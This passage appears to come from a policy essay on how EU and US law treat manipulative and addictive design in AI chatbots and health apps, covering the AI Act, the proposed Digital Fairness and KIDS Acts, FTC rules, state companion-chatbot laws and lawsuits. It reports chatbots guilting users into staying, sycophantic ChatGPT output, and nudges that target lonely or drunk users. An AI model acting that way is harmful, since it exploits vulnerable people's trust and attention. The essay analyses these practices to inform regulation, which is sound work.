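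Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm when the technique is purposefully manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* favours the second reading, because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, but that reading still has to account for the word "purposefully". The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will have to settle the matter. The question is especially important for learned nudges, because software can find a manipulative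 message that nobody was looking for.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The Act's preamble adds that harm may accumulate over time. Months of bad nights might therefore count as significant, even though one lost hour of sleep hardly would.

Lawmakers added two bans to Article 5 in 2026, neither of which concerns engagement. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and took effect on 2 December, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* reports. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

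Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating people through their interfaces. An online platform is a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network, so the article doesn't cover most health apps and private chatbots. It also exempts practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers.

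The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to almost every business that deals with consumers. It forbids misleading practices, aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence, and other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts people's economic decisions. The European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets economic decisions broadly, so staying in a free app may count as one.

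### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would state explicitly that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could then break consumer law by manipulating people into staying, even if they bought nothing.

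EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. Article 10 would also ban ten designs outright, so regulators would not have to prove harm each time. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), which describes a leaked draft, lists the ten designs, including presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision, and faking a notification that someone has contacted them.

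Article 17 deals with addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, this proposal and another from the same autumn are the first to use the term in the operative part of EU legislation. The article covers autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that companies would have to let adults switch off features that the companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it.

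The Commission considered requiring companies to leave such features off unless people asked for them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people come to hate. The evidence on defaults supports her. If the features are on by default, the option to turn them off will probably be most useful to people who were already trying to cut down. However, the proposal would ban interfaces designed to get round its rules, which could help stop companies from hiding the off switch.

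Another dispute concerns vulnerable people. Existing law mentions infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability, and the proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable, but Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test will exclude ordinary exhaustion and loneliness, which software can exploit long before they become grave. The Commission's preferred option had also included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising does not appear to include one.

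None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the text entered into force, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

The Commission's other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, covers companion apps and general chatbots that children can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companies would have to assess the risks before release and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that Article 14, which sets out these duties, doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable.

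### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

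Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This is a serious obstacle to a case about guilt or loneliness. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm.

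New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires such reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. People harmed by a breach of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

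An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. It would also have required independent audits. Legislators removed both provisions, so the final law does not regulate what chatbots are trained to optimise for.

The rules for health products depend largely on what the company claims. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but Congress exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that promises to help people drink less is probably a wellness product. If the same app promised to treat alcohol use disorder, its maker might have to show that it was safe and effective, and the number of times people open the app would not show that. A company can therefore avoid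 the stricter rules by wording its claims carefully, even if many of its users are ill.

Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A doctor can check a recommendation against medical guidelines but can't see which drug company paid for it. Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the anti-kickback law, which requires an improper payment. That law wouldn't cover software that learned to raise its own maker's subscription revenue, because no such payment would be involved.

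### Two messages under these rules

The table applies the rules to the drinking app's 11 p.m. streak warning and to a companion chatbot that claims it will be hurt if the user leaves. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules' wording, not court decisions.

| Rule | Streak-loss warning | "I'll be hurt if you leave" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Probably allowed, unless serious harm builds up | Banned if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely |
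| AI Act, vulnerability | Banned only if it exploits a listed vulnerability and significant harm is likely | The same, and loneliness alone may not count |
| Digital Services Act | Doesn't apply to a private app | Doesn't apply to most private chatbots |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Hard to challenge, because the message is true | Possibly misleading or aggressive |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | User could switch streaks off | User could switch the feature off, and it may be banned as manipulative |
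| KIDS Act (proposed) | Not covered by the chatbot rules | Probably banned where children can use the chatbot |
| FTC's general powers | Hard to show substantial injury | Possibly deceptive, if people believe it and stay |
| New York and California | Not covered | Allowed, with reminders for some or all users |

The chatbot's plea is easier to challenge because it contains a false statement. Requiring the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI system may not remove the pressure to stay. Roeingh cites a bot that acts upset when a child leaves as an example of regular use starting to become reliance.

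A promise of "one more thing" would be harder to catch than either message in the table. It kept people longest in the farewell experiments, but it need not be false, it doesn't appeal to sympathy, and a single promise is not a repeated request. A regulator might call it manipulative under the proposed Article 10, but would probably need the company's test results in order to show that people stayed without wanting to.

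A personalised streak warning is as hard to investigate as a clinical alert produced by machine learning. Each message gives the correct streak count, even if the software sends it mainly to people who are drunk, lonely or awake late at night.

### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Lawsuits so far have focused on much more serious harms than a chatbot delaying a user's goodbye. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's owner, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. In October 2025, the company had announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

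Families have brought similar claims. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to depend on it and failed to protect him when he was suicidal. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

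Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a consumer-protection case, but it can't collect damages outside the bankruptcy process.

The bankruptcy also put users' conversations up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. People who confided in a character trusted one company with their conversations, and another company may now own those conversations.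 A duty of loyalty attached to the data would also bind the new owner.

### Objections to regulation

The most common complaint about such rules is that they are vague. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argues that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use could apply to books and television. Vague wording is a fair concern, but a list of forbidden practices tells companies what they can't do. Legislators also don't need a medical diagnosis to object when a company's AI ignores a user's goodbye. New tactics will always emerge before the list covers them, so a general rule is still useful.

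Technology companies, including Apple, Google and TikTok, have also told the Commission that existing law is enough, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that many of these designs are already illegal, but replies that this hasn't stopped them from spreading. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the EU's consumer protection chief has cited a figure of 97% of popular platforms using dark patterns. The figure suggests weak enforcement at least as much as missing rules.

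Free speech law is a bigger obstacle to regulation in the United States, where courts may treat limits on what software tells people as limits on speech. In December 2024, a federal judge blocked a Californian rule against sending children notifications at night and during school hours. But in May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Rules against false commercial claims are easier to defend in court than rules about how warm a chatbot may be. Critics have called an Australian proposal to ban chatbots that create emotional intimacy "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

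Strict rules can also take away useful tools. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots, because he thought it might ban them from using such products entirely. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears that states will adopt conflicting rules.

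Chatbot memory shows how hard it can be to write a good rule. The KIDS Act would stop chatbots from using a child's earlier conversations, because remembering them can deepen attachment. But as Roeingh points out, a chatbot that forgets that a child was suicidal last night may miss the danger today. The proposal allows an exception for safety, but the company would then have to keep the sensitive information and use it only for that purpose. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a US federal bill would also treat memory as potentially addictive, along with avatars, typing bubbles and conversations of more than two hours. Such a list would cover features of many helpful products without changing the reward that chatbots are optimised for.

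The hardest practical question is who has to prove harm. Users see only their own messages, while the company has the test results. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes making companies show that their designs don't exploit people's vulnerabilities. But showing that a design harms no small group can require more users than a small company has. A fairer rule might require every company to record the rewards used to train its system, its tests and the known risks, and require only companies with many users to run long trials. If a company had no record, the court could presume that its design caused the alleged harm.

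### Audits and ethics review

An outside auditor can examine patterns that a complaint about one message can't reveal. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo independent audits every year and to assess risks to people's physical and mental well-being. Most health apps and companion apps are far too small for these requirements to apply, even though their users may be more vulnerable.

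An auditor judging a learned nudge would need to know what the software was rewarded for, which messages it could choose from, what the results were for different groups of users and which versions the company rejected. The auditor would also need internal warnings, such as those from OpenAI's staff about the flattering version of ChatGPT. A sample of conversations might have revealed the flattery, but not why OpenAI released that version.

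A duty to audit can easily fail, as it has with hiring software. New York City requires employers who use certain automated tools to publish an audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The law left employers to decide whether their tools were covered, so a missing audit didn't prove a breach. An audit law for nudging would need a clearer test of who is covered, and auditors who don't depend on the company for their next contract.

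Ethics review could take place before anyone is exposed. American rules on research with human subjects apply mainly to studies that the federal government funds or conducts, and to those that support applications for new drugs and devices, so companies can usually run A/B tests without outside approval. In 2014, researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds to see whether the users' own posts became happier or sadder. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that nobody had asked the users for permission. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, concluded that its review board did not need to approve the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

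Reviewing only experiments would give companies a reason to avoid review by releasing untested versions to everyone. Public opinion might encourage this. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that people often disapproved of randomly testing two policies when they would have accepted either one imposed on everybody. Yet a company that tests a reminder on 1% of its users exposes fewer people to a mistake and is more likely to notice it.

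It would therefore make more sense to review risky changes whether or not the company plans to test them. An ethics board should review a system that learns when to contact people with depression, but it doesn't need to review a new button colour. The board can't approve each message, but it could approve the system's reward, the range of permitted messages and the groups to protect, and decide in advance which results would require stopping the system. Ash's new prompts already go through clinical review, but an outside board could also question the choice of next-day retention as the target.
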